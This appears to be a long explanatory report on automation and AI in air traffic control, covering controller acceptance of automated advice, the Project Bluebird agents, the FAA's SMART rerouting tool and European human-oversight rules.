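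The FAA's datalink programme calculated that it saved almost 6 million minutes of communication and prevented almost 1.6 million readback errors between May 2019 and June 2024. Both figures must be estimates, because the avoided conversations never took place. The time saved averages about 3,200 minutes a day for the whole country. If it were shared equally among 200 sectors, an illustrative number, each would have gained about 16 minutes a day. The gain would have been smaller in the early years and larger later, as more centres joined. The time is also saved a few seconds at a time, which helps a busy controller but gives little opportunity to plan.

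Nobody appears to have measured what controllers did with the radio time that datalink freed. The simulations that the National Research Council reviewed mainly measured efficiency, workload, opinions and response times. The NextGen Advisory Committee listed the use of freed radio time for other tasks, such as sending new routes earlier, as a topic for future studies.

Some weak evidence supports each view of the controller's role. Datalink suits instructions that can wait 20 seconds, so a controller who wants to use it has a reason to decide earlier. But controllers in simulations sometimes went back to voice because of the delay, which let them keep deciding late. In heavy traffic, other team members could take over some of the radar controller's messages, an unexpected benefit that fits the view that tools mainly help people handle more aircraft. Controllers also have new problems to watch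 for, including unanswered messages, lost sessions and crews that accept a route but don't fly it.

Datalink should at least make the question easier to answer. The computer can record when a controller sends each message, so researchers could compare those times with the predicted times of conflicts, before and after a centre gained a new kind of message. They would have to include voice instructions too, or controllers who moved only their early instructions to datalink would seem to have started planning further ahead.

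### A channel that a computer can use

Datalink also removes a practical obstacle to automating the decision itself. A person or a synthetic voice has to say a spoken clearance, and a pilot has to enter it. With datalink, a program on the ground can compose a clearance and send it as a digital message that the aircraft's computer can load. AERA's designers intended this in 1981, and developers of AI agents now propose it.

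The aircraft's side can be automated to different degrees. The National Research Council described three:

- the pilot accepts the message and then enters the instruction by hand;
- accepting the message also loads the instruction into the flight management system;
- the instruction loads on arrival and changes the aircraft's path unless the pilot intervenes.

American practice today is close to the middle arrangement, except that the pilot presses a separate button to load the route and then executes it. This gives the crew a chance to reject a bad instruction if they examine it. Pilots in the studies generally liked automatic loading because it saved work and avoided typing errors. The Council worried that it would also encourage pilots to accept messages with less thought, and that they might assume an instruction had loaded when it had not. One study found that pilots were better at spotting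 inappropriate routes on a map than in text.

If a program on the ground composed the clearances and the aircraft used the third arrangement, computers could control traffic between themselves while the controller and the pilot watched. The Council pointed out this possibility in 1998, although planners did not intend it at the time. The equipment now in service could carry such messages, but when a message fails and no reply comes, the controller still has to pick up the radio. A program that issued its own clearances would need an equally dependable way to reach the pilot.

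## 2010 to 2026: AI that proposes or issues the controller's instructions

Datalink delivers a clearance that somebody has already chosen. In the 2010s, European researchers began testing how controllers respond when a computer chooses the clearance and offers it as advice. Others have since built programs, called software agents, that issue every instruction in a simulated sector.

Few of these tools have reached a working control room. *Solution space path planning* (2026), which proposes a new algorithm for en-route control, attributes this to controllers' limited acceptance. Carvell and colleagues put more of the blame on researchers, for simplifying the task until it no longer matched the job. Both explanations may be right, since controllers have good reason to reject a tool that doesn't fit their work.

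### Judging someone else's solution

Controllers who work out their own solution learn about the traffic as they go. Suppose a tool recommends turning AEU666 right by 15 degrees so that BAW123 can keep climbing. A controller who had thought of this turn would already have looked at the airspace to the right of AEU666 and considered where the flight has to leave the sector, but one who receives the turn as advice may have done neither. That controller then has to check that the turn keeps the two aircraft apart, does not bring AEU666 close to a third, and still lets it leave the sector at the agreed point and level.

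A computer can do much of this checking, as URET did with trial plans. But it can't check the advice against facts it doesn't have, such as a storm that a pilot has just reported by radio. The controller has to remember those facts, which is hard for someone who starts from the tool's answer. A full check may take about as long as solving the conflict, and a controller who only has time for a quick one has to trust the tool.

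### Disguised replays

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment on whether controllers prefer advice that resembles their own solutions. Sixteen experienced controllers first solved a series of simulated conflicts by hand. Each conflict appeared four times, altered so that the controllers would not recognise it. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice that appeared to come from a computer.

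When the controllers returned, they saw the same conflicts, each with a suggested change of heading, speed or both, which they had 15 seconds to accept or reject. Half of the suggestions were replays of the controller's own solution, and the rest came from a colleague who had solved the conflict differently but safely. The controllers thought all the advice came from automation, and afterwards they said they had not recognised their own solutions.

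| | Advice accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's own solution | 75.0% | 4.9 s |
| Colleague's solution | 56.6% | 5.9 s |
| Busy traffic | 74.6% | 5.1 s |
| Light traffic | 57.0% | 5.7 s |

Controllers preferred their own solutions, but the amount of traffic affected acceptance about as much. Westin suggests that they accepted more advice in busy traffic because time pressure kept them from evaluating it fully. Accepting more may also have been sensible, because help is more useful to a busy controller and the researchers had told them, correctly, that every suggestion would solve the conflict. Since every suggestion was safe, the experiment shows which safe solutions controllers prefer but can't show whether they would have caught a dangerous one.

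The researchers also compared two rules for what happened if the controller did not answer within 15 seconds. The tool either did nothing or carried out its own suggestion. They detected no difference, probably because controllers seldom let the time run out. The choice of rule would matter most to a controller who was too busy to answer.

The task was simpler than real control. All aircraft stayed at 29,000 feet, there was no wind, and the simulation ran at four times normal speed.

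Controllers rejected their own solutions in 64 of 256 cases, or 25 per cent, although *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page about the follow-up project, gives the number as 61. Even a tool that copied a controller exactly might therefore have a quarter of its advice rejected. Controllers also rejected more than 40 per cent of their colleagues' workable solutions, so a rejection is weak evidence that the advice was bad.

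### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested three possible reasons why controllers might reject automated advice, with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Controllers might solve the same conflict differently each time, they might dislike advice that comes from a machine, or they might be unable to understand the advice from the display.

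Each participant solved the same right-angle conflict four times, as a test of consistency. Eleven of the 14 used the same basic idea at least three times. Seven mostly sent the aircraft they turned first behind the other one, and four mostly sent it in front. Participants were much less consistent about details, and only three turned the same aircraft to the right at least three times. A replay contains one exact set of details, so a controller may reject it while agreeing with the idea behind it. This is the most plausible explanation for the 25 per cent, although Westin and colleagues could not confirm it.

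To test for dislike of machines, researchers gave five experienced controllers advice attributed sometimes to a human controller and sometimes to automation. The test was inconclusive because the controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, leaving too few rejections to compare. In a questionnaire, they rated the advice attributed to a human as slightly safer, even though the solutions were identical.

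The nine trainees tried two displays, one of which showed more about how other aircraft limited the available headings and speeds. They found the reason for a suggestion easier to understand with the more detailed display but did not accept more advice with it. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

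Two participants in the test with experienced controllers reported accepting advice they disagreed with. This is more worrying than the rejections, because accepting bad advice can lead to a loss of separation between aircraft, while rejecting good advice wastes only a little time. An acceptance rate doesn't show how often this happens, since it includes all accepted advice, whether or not the controller agreed with it.

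Westin and colleagues suggest that a new tool could begin by imitating its user and then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. This might help controllers accept a good tool during the difficult first few months. But Westin warns that controllers can come to trust a personalised system regardless of how well it performs. A controller who has stopped checking advice because it always looked familiar may not start again when the advice begins to change. Personal styles could also make handovers harder, because the next controller has to understand what the previous one and the tool were doing.

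### Advice that explains itself

MAHALO, a later European project, generated advice with machine learning instead of replaying recordings. According to *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, the project combined a neural network, which learned from examples, with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The reinforcement learning was meant to produce optimised solutions. The team also used conventional data analysis to work out what each controller preferred, according to Linköping University.

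Thirty-six controllers in Italy and Sweden then worked with the system in simulations. The researchers varied how much the display explained and whether the advice matched the individual controller, matched the group's usual solution, or was the optimised solution. According to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the display could show present and future traffic, the intended manoeuvre, and a reason expressed as rules.

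*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* names four kinds of AI, according to whether the advice resembles the controller's own and whether it is explained. An AI that gives dissimilar advice is a "stupid AI" if it offers no explanation and a "peculiar AI" if it does. An AI that gives similar advice is a "confusing AI" without an explanation and a "perfect AI" with one.

These names wrongly imply that familiar advice is right and unfamiliar advice is strange. A tool might find a better solution that the controller would never have chosen. It might also recommend a familiar solution that is wrong this time, perhaps because it has no data about a storm. The "perfect" combination would then be the most dangerous, because the advice looks right and comes with a convincing reason.

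Bonelli told CORDIS that the project's challenge was finding the right balance between automation and human control. The team asked where AI would be most useful and whether it should act by itself or support the controller's decision.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

An experiment with airline pilots compared these two kinds of help. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots fly three simulated trips in which something went wrong, and asked them to choose an airport to divert to. All the pilots had a tablet that listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. The researchers divided them into four groups of eight:

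- One group had only the list.
- A second group also received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began.
- A third group had continuous support, which meant that coloured marks pointed out possible problems at each airport, in normal flight as well as in the emergency, but the tablet never recommended one.
- The fourth group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

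Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to encourage pilots to reason backward, starting from the suggested answer and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. They hoped continuous support would encourage pilots to reason forward from the situation to a decision.

The third trip tested whether pilots would notice something the tablet left out. They were flying to Hamburg when a power failure closed the airport. The tablet recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but many other flights bound for Hamburg would also go there, and Hanover was running out of capacity. The tablet did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it ignored anything not in the list.

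| Support | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| List only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The difference between the pilots with recommendations and those with only the list is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence that continuous support is better than recommendations is much weaker. If it were no better, groups this small would still show a gap of at least 6 to 4 in its favour about 30 per cent of the time. Continuous support could also mislead pilots. It marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red, and pilots who knew the water hardly mattered still found the red hard to ignore.

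Recommendations did not save time compared with continuous support. After an engine failure on the first trip, all three groups with AI support decided faster than the group with only the list, by about 85 to 119 seconds on average. On the second trip, when a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the statistical evidence is weak. Many of them had already settled on Casablanca as their emergency destination, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

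The interviews suggest that a useful explanation would tell pilots what the system takes into account. Seventeen pilots wanted to know this, for example whether the flying time included the approach, while only three asked why it recommended a particular airport. A list of what the system ignores might have helped more at Hamburg than an account of how it ranked Hanover first. However, the pilots had been told about the omission in general terms, and most of those given recommendations still missed it.

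The study covers one rare decision, with minutes to make it, while a controller makes many decisions an hour. The closest equivalent for controllers is the display in Westin's experiments, which shows the headings and speeds that would bring a selected aircraft into conflict. *Solution space path planning* argues that such displays let controllers choose freely while seeing the consequences. Several of Westin's participants found the display helped them use speed changes, which they rarely use in en-route airspace. Several also felt "driven" by it when they were busy and began reacting to the display instead of assessing the conflict, so leaving the choice to controllers does not guarantee that they will plan.

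### Two agents on a trainee course

An agent that issues clearances itself must also do the parts of the job that a system making recommendations leaves to the controller. According to Carvell and colleagues, the system that has come closest to automating the controller's decisions is ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. They say it is not yet in operation and is based on rules of thumb rather than the latest AI.

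Their own work is part of Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The project built a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of British airspace and used it to give software agents the exams from NATS's first course for en-route controllers. Written exams, such as those for doctors and lawyers that researchers have given language models, can't test a task in which each instruction changes what happens next.

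The Hawk agent follows rules that its developers drew from expert interviews, discussions with instructors and training materials. Some rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level. The Falcon agent is an optimiser. It represents each flight as a series of points and levels, and repeatedly adjusts them in search of an efficient set of paths that meets the safety and exit requirements.

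Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exam exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report, and a certified assessor then gave a final grade for each competency. A candidate needs a satisfactory grade in every competency to pass.

The exam was easier than the one trainees take. The agents sent instructions straight to the simulator, so nobody graded their radio communication. The team also left out human factors, such as recovering from mistakes, and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance.

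| Satisfactory grade in: | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon did well at coordination because its developers required every solution to meet the agreed exit conditions. In January, Hawk failed to get three aircraft to their exit levels, and one missed by so much that it affected two sectors above. After Hawk's developers revised the rules, every aircraft in the August exam reached its agreed level.

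The developers also changed Hawk so that it identified conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance. The assessor had complained in January that Hawk's plans were short-term and not always fully developed, but praised its forward planning in August. This bears on the claim that AI leaves the strategic work to people, because the agent had to take over some of the planning to do the tactical job well.

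Three half-hour runs are a small sample, and the grades depend on judgment. To check how well instructors agreed, the team had at least seven of them independently grade each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and it was about the same for agents as for trainees.

Familiarity may also affect the grades. In January, Hawk scored better than Falcon at controlling, partly because it used techniques that instructors recognised, while Falcon looked for highly optimised paths. Controllers in Westin's research preferred familiar solutions even when the alternatives were safe, and instructors may too. But recognisable behaviour is also useful, because a controller who can predict an agent's next action can notice sooner when something is wrong.

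### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring separation

Both agents failed on safety, although neither lost separation in the runs that the assessor's comments describe. The assessor recorded six occasions on which Hawk had not ensured separation. Hawk also gave one clearance that was unsafe, apparently because it issued the necessary headings only afterwards.

Keeping aircraft apart means that they never come closer than the separation minimum. NATS's fail-safe method has the stricter aim of ensuring separation. An agent can keep aircraft apart without ensuring separation if its predictions turn out to be right.

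Suppose BAW123 is level at 30,000 feet and an agent clears it straight to 36,000, through AEU666's level of 34,000. With the distances from the original example, the two aircraft come within 5 miles of each other after about 4.9 minutes. If BAW123 climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, it will reach 35,000 feet after two and a half minutes, so the agent predicts no problem. But if the crew starts the climb a minute late and the aircraft climbs at only 1,200 feet a minute, it will be at about 34,700 feet after 4.9 minutes, and the pair will lose separation.

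A controller who follows the NATS method would clear BAW123 to 33,000 feet and let it climb higher only after it had passed AEU666. Even if the crew climbed slowly or the radio failed, BAW123 would stay at least 1,000 feet below AEU666.

The difference matters even more when supervising an agent than when controlling by hand. If the agent stops working after clearing BAW123 to 33,000 feet, the supervisor can deal with this pair later, but if it stops after clearing the flight to 36,000, the supervisor has less than five minutes to notice the slow climb and correct it. In the earlier calculation, a controller taking over 30 aircraft needed almost five minutes to deal with the first conflict, even with an alarm. If Hawk's six failures occurred over its three half-hour runs, it failed once every 15 minutes on average, and any of those failures could leave a supervisor with an urgent problem.

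Fail-safe clearances therefore give people time to take over, which is part of what AERA's designers wanted from stored backup clearances.

### How Mallard plans

A newer Bluebird agent, Mallard, tests for this kind of failure before it acts. Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes, each with a parallel lane on either side (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026). The two outer lanes are 7 nautical miles apart. Aircraft should stay within 1 nautical mile of their lane, so two aircraft in opposite outer lanes remain at least 5 nautical miles apart.

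Mallard repeats the following steps every few seconds:

1. It makes an efficient plan for every aircraft in the sector or due within 15 minutes, as if there were no conflicts.
2. It simulates these plans up to an hour ahead with different winds and pilot delays. It also simulates 15 minutes in which no aircraft receives any further instruction.
3. It takes the earliest conflict and tries standard solutions in a fixed order. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, it first tries moving both to parallel lanes, then descending one, then climbing one.
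4. It simulates the whole sector again after each change. If another conflict appears, it tries to solve that too, and if it gets stuck, it undoes its last change and tries the next option.
5. It accepts the first complete plan in which it finds no conflict.

Mallard searches at most three solutions deep. With five standard solutions, that gives no more than 125 combinations of three, few enough to search quickly. It may miss a more efficient plan, but its solutions stay simple and recognisable.

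Mallard also ties its instructions to events instead of clock times. For example, it plans to return one aircraft to its route once the two are more than 5 miles apart, so the instruction still makes sense if wind delays either of them. Kent and colleagues contrast this approach with reinforcement learning, which makes decisions that are hard to explain and often produces many tiny changes in heading or speed that would overload pilots.

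The 15-minute test addresses the weakness that the assessor found in Hawk and Falcon, but it gives less assurance than stopping BAW123 at 33,000 feet, which is safe in any wind. Mallard can only show that no conflict occurred in the cases it simulated, which may not include a rare combination of wind and delay. Its results also depend on accurate data and aircraft models, as Kent and colleagues acknowledge.

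If Mallard finds no safe plan, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels, regardless of their agreed exit conditions, and alerts the controller. Kent and colleagues count this as a failure in their tests. The controller would receive a problem the agent could not solve, and two aircraft that no longer meet the agreements with neighbouring sectors.

Controllers would also take over when severe weather forced aircraft off the fixed routes, because Mallard's design does not cover that. This is very close to the arrangement Bainbridge criticised in 1983, because controllers would have to do the whole job on the hardest days after getting little practice on ordinary ones.

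Mallard is at an early stage. Its developers have tried it on a small number of training exercises but have not yet put it through the full assessment used for Hawk and Falcon. British controllers and instructors who reviewed its logic with the developers found that logic broadly familiar and the proposed manoeuvres sound.

### What Mallard's controller would see

Kent and colleagues propose two displays. A detailed one, intended for training and for reviewing exercises afterwards, would let a controller replay each conflict and see which solutions Mallard chose and why. The display for live traffic would show much less:

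- the planned path of every aircraft, with the points at which Mallard expects a clearance to be needed;
- clearances that are ready for the controller to review and issue;
- conflict alerts with suggested solutions.

Mallard would show its reasoning only when controllers asked for it, because showing it by default might overload them. The developers have built prototypes of both displays but have not yet tested how well they work with controllers.

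The planned paths would be visible all the time, so controllers could follow the traffic before a problem arose, much as pilots in the study did with continuous support. But each clearance would still arrive as a finished recommendation, and the proposed list doesn't show what Mallard has left out. A controller might therefore approve a turn towards a storm for the same reason that pilots chose Hanover.

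Kent and colleagues want Mallard to handle routine conflicts so that controllers can attend to strategic coordination, unusual situations and the wider flow of traffic. Whether controllers would have time for this depends partly on how long they take to review clearances. If a sector handles 40 aircraft an hour and each needs five clearances, the controller has 200 reviews to do every hour. At 5 seconds each, about as long as Westin's controllers took to respond, reviews would take about 17 minutes of every hour. But those controllers had been told that every suggestion worked. A proper check could take 15 seconds, in which case reviews would fill 50 minutes and leave little time for strategic work.

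The developers could save that time by letting Mallard issue routine clearances without approval. The controller would then be supervising a machine in Sheridan's strict sense, and would need the agent to ensure separation before issuing a clearance, because there might be no time to correct the clearance once it had been sent.

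## 2024 to 2026: AI tools in service and the rules for human oversight

Project Bluebird's agents have so far worked only in simulations. In the United States, the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) on 21 September 2026 for three airports around Washington: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. Unlike Bluebird's agents, SMART advises traffic managers, and controllers still separate the aircraft.

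### What SMART recommends and who decides

Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company, is building SMART under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. According to FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization*, the contract also covers a new data platform for the FAA's command centre, and SMART is a tool within that platform. The company already sold similar software to airlines, including Alaska Airlines, for the dispatchers who plan their flights.

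SMART combines about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing. It forecasts where traffic will exceed what an airport or a block of airspace can handle, and recommends other routes or departure times. Davis's *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* reports that SMART uses machine learning to make predictions and is not generative AI, the kind that writes text.

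The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer that gives the agency and airlines a shared view before flights depart. SMART then updates its forecasts during the day. Officials eventually want it to predict airspace conditions up to six months ahead, according to FLYING's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. At that range it could use schedules and seasonal patterns, but could not predict where a particular storm will be. Even a forecast a few hours ahead covers a much longer period than a conflict probe, which covers 20 minutes.

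The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* gives an example from the transport department. A cargo flight from Tampa was due at Dallas-Fort Worth when there were more arrivals than the airport could handle. SMART recommended a shorter route to the south, controllers accepted it, and the flight arrived 12 minutes early.

FAA specialists in Washington review a recommendation and send it to the command centre in Virginia, which passes it to the facilities concerned. Local managers then decide whether to use it, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) instead reports that local controllers accept it, and that the airline can also refuse. The difference matters because a manager who accepts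 a reroute does not have to separate the traffic it brings.

An example with invented numbers shows how a planning tool affects controllers. Suppose SMART forecasts nine aircraft in a sector at 4 p.m. and recommends sending six more through it to avoid a storm. The traffic manager agrees, because the controller there can handle 15. If the storm then spreads and four other pilots ask to turn into the sector, the controller has 19 aircraft. SMART's forecast has helped determine how much tactical work the controller faces, even though SMART issued no clearances.

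### The case for SMART and its first results

The FAA argues that it and the airlines plan with different data and on different timelines, so they may not discover a problem until a flight is at the gate, taxiing or in the air, when fewer remedies are left. An aircraft that waits at the gate also burns much less fuel than one that circles near its destination. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that better weather information sometimes shows a flight can go where the older system would have ruled it out.

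The FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October and to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November. By then, the FAA reported, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over 50 days.

Delta Air Lines said that 29 of its flights accepted SMART reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November. If the national total counts flights in the same way, these make up about a sixth of it. Such a concentration makes sense for a tool that helps most in bad weather, but it means that a few stormy days could dominate the average.

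The savings depend on an estimate of what each flight would have done without SMART. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* repeats an FAA claim that a flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. If this was the cargo flight that arrived 12 minutes early, both figures can be right only if it would otherwise have arrived 30 minutes late. An average for rerouted flights also leaves out any delay they caused to other flights.

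SMART has probably shortened some flights, but the published results don't cover safety or controllers' workload. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised that SMART would reduce stress on controllers. The FAA could test that promise by comparing days with similar weather before and after SMART was introduced, to see how often sectors received more aircraft than planned.

### Objections in Congress and from the unions

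Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs" for an unproven system, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*. He called for its suspension on the day it launched. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a conversation with FAA administrator Bryan Bedford then eased some of his worries. But a week later Beyer co-led a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes him as saying that the agency should first use controller feedback and independently verified testing to show that the tool is safe.

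The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, said it had not been involved in the design, testing or implementation of the FAA's SMART tool, although its members handle the resulting traffic. It therefore could not "speak to its effect on the air traffic control workforce", according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*. A leader of the airline dispatchers' union was also noncommittal about SMART's effects.

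Other House Democrats asked GAO to audit the programme. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports their concern that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information. People usually use that word for generative AI. With a predictive system like SMART, the danger is better described as a wrong forecast of a sector's traffic, which may look exactly like a right one.

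The objection about testing is stronger. Officials say SMART went through phased operational tests, staff training and assessments before it expanded beyond Washington. But the FAA deployed it nationwide on day 50 of a planned 90-day evaluation. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive information showing that the FAA had properly validated the tool, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. The tests may have been good, but outsiders can't judge them without the results.

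The same letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the expansion. The stop is poor evidence against SMART. A telecommunications failure caused it, and the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor because SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*. The lawmakers were still right to ask what happens when SMART itself fails. Controllers could keep separating aircraft, but traffic managers would have to plan without SMART. That may be easy in 2026, while they remember how, and harder once the new platform has replaced their old software.

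### The roles that Europe expects

European planners have been more explicit about where they want automation to lead. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership of public bodies and industry, coordinates the EU's air traffic management research and publishes a master plan. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, which is part of that plan, describes four roles for the person. The conflict between BAW123 and AEU666 shows how they differ:

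| Level and role | What the controller does about the conflict |
|---|---|
| 1. Enhanced decision-maker | Sees all the workable options and chooses one |
| 2. Director | Receives the best solution the tool has found, improves it if necessary, and has the final say |
| 3. Supervisor | Decides whether the automation should guide these two aircraft, and can override it |
| 4. Safeguarder | Watches a system that solves the conflict itself, and takes on more of the work if the system nears its limits |

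Under the roadmap, Europe would be at level 0 in 2030, although with some AI support, and at level 2 by 2035. By 2045, certain phases of flight would reach level 4, with routine messages sent between machines instead of spoken.

None of these roles is clearly strategic. In the first two, the controller makes the same decisions with more help. A supervisor makes a larger choice, about which aircraft to hand over, but a safeguarder mostly monitors. The safeguarder also relies on the system to detect when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. If the system fails to do so, the controller may have to take over without an alarm, which is the worse case in the earlier takeover calculation.

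The plan would also tie controllers' qualifications to the system they operate instead of to particular sectors, so that they could work across a wider area. This would make staffing more flexible. But some of what controllers learn about where their tools are unreliable may apply only in the sectors where they learned it.

In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, Baumgartner writes as SESAR coordinator for the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) that "we have not decided what the role of the air traffic controller is". He says that since 2012, concepts in the master plan have ranged from the controller disappearing completely, to becoming a system manager with oversight duties, to being an essential member of a human-machine team.

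His complaint still holds, even though he has a professional interest in the answer and the roadmap sets out definite roles with dates. A controller who qualifies in 2027 could be a director after eight years and a safeguarder after 18, and these jobs require different skills. Baumgartner adds that the industry has not settled who is liable when a person and an AI system share a decision, which he calls perhaps the biggest neglected issue in the debate.

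### What the oversight rules require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI into six levels by how much the person still does. At levels 1A and 1B, AI assists a person. At 2A and 2B, the two work as a team, and the AI may carry out some decisions under the person's direction or supervision. At 3A and 3B, the AI decides and acts, and a person can override it only at 3A. SESAR's roadmap links its own levels of automation to EASA's.

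In 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07). IFATCA had representatives in the group that worked on them. The proposal builds on EASA's earlier guidance for machine learning at levels 1 and 2. Under that guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system is meant to work, monitor whether it is still within them, and give operators explanations they can use. These measures should reduce surprises from machine-learning tools, although developers may define the conditions badly.

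The EU's AI Act has broader rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
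- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 applies to air traffic control only indirectly. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the operation of road traffic and electricity supply, but not air traffic. For aviation, the Act instead amended the EU's aviation safety law. The EU must now take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. A European conflict probe that used AI would therefore have to meet Article 14's requirements in whatever form the aviation rules adopt them.

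The requirements for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 14 will not automatically apply in control centres on either date, because that depends on when the EU adopts the aviation rules.

None of this applies to SMART, because it is American. The closest US equivalent is M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, train its operators and provide human oversight. Traffic control systems are one of its examples of high-impact AI, but it is unclear whether the transport department has classed SMART that way.

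### Overseeing one decision and overseeing the system

Rules like these can be met on paper by putting a person in front of a screen. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a way to check whether that person can accomplish anything. They define oversight by its purpose, which is to make harm from an AI system less likely or less severe. Someone must be able to monitor the system and to intervene. They also separate three kinds of oversight, which would look something like this for SMART:

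| Kind of oversight | What it involves | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Stopping or changing single outputs before they do harm | A traffic manager rejects a reroute towards a growing storm |
| Systemic | Correcting the system or the way people use it, often after studying many cases | Analysts find that traffic forecasts are too low on stormy afternoons, and retrain the system |
| Compliance | Enforcing regulations and contracts | A regulator suspends the tool until the FAA completes a required test |

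Real-time oversight cannot replace systemic oversight. Suppose SMART underestimates a sector's traffic by two aircraft whenever storms build in the afternoon. A traffic manager who sees this happen once will reasonably attribute it to the weather. The pattern becomes visible only when somebody compares weeks of forecasts with the actual traffic. Controllers could help because they notice when a sector is busier than planned, which is a practical reason to involve their union.

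Overseeing compliance is awkward in the United States because the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates aviation safety. GAO can investigate and publish its findings, but it can't order the FAA to switch SMART off.

### Testing the claim that the human decides

Officials and the vendor have answered most criticism of SMART by saying that people make the decisions. Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told KUNR that the machine never makes a decision. That is formally true, but Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Their conditions for monitoring and intervening suggest checking whether the person has the information, the time, the skill and the authority to refuse.

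Information is the hardest condition for SMART to meet. A traffic manager can check whether a proposed route looks sensible on a weather map, but can't recalculate a forecast that draws on 200 streams of data. Bainbridge pointed out this problem in 1983. The manager could judge SMART better with a record of its accuracy in similar weather and a list of what it leaves out.

Traffic managers should usually have more time than controllers, since SMART makes most of its recommendations well before anything urgent happens. Delta said that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations. If all 58 came in one 16-hour day, one would arrive about every 17 minutes, which is manageable. If a line of storms meant that all 58 came within three hours, one would arrive about every three minutes, when traffic managers were also busiest with other work.

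The people reviewing SMART's advice in 2026 learned to plan reroutes without it, so they probably have the skill to judge it, but their successors may not. Gaube and colleagues call this a dilemma because using an AI system can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The short-term concern is training. The lawmakers' October letter said that some frontline staff heard about SMART only days before the launch or not at all. That is hard to reconcile with officials' statements that employees had been trained, unless the two sides mean different employees.

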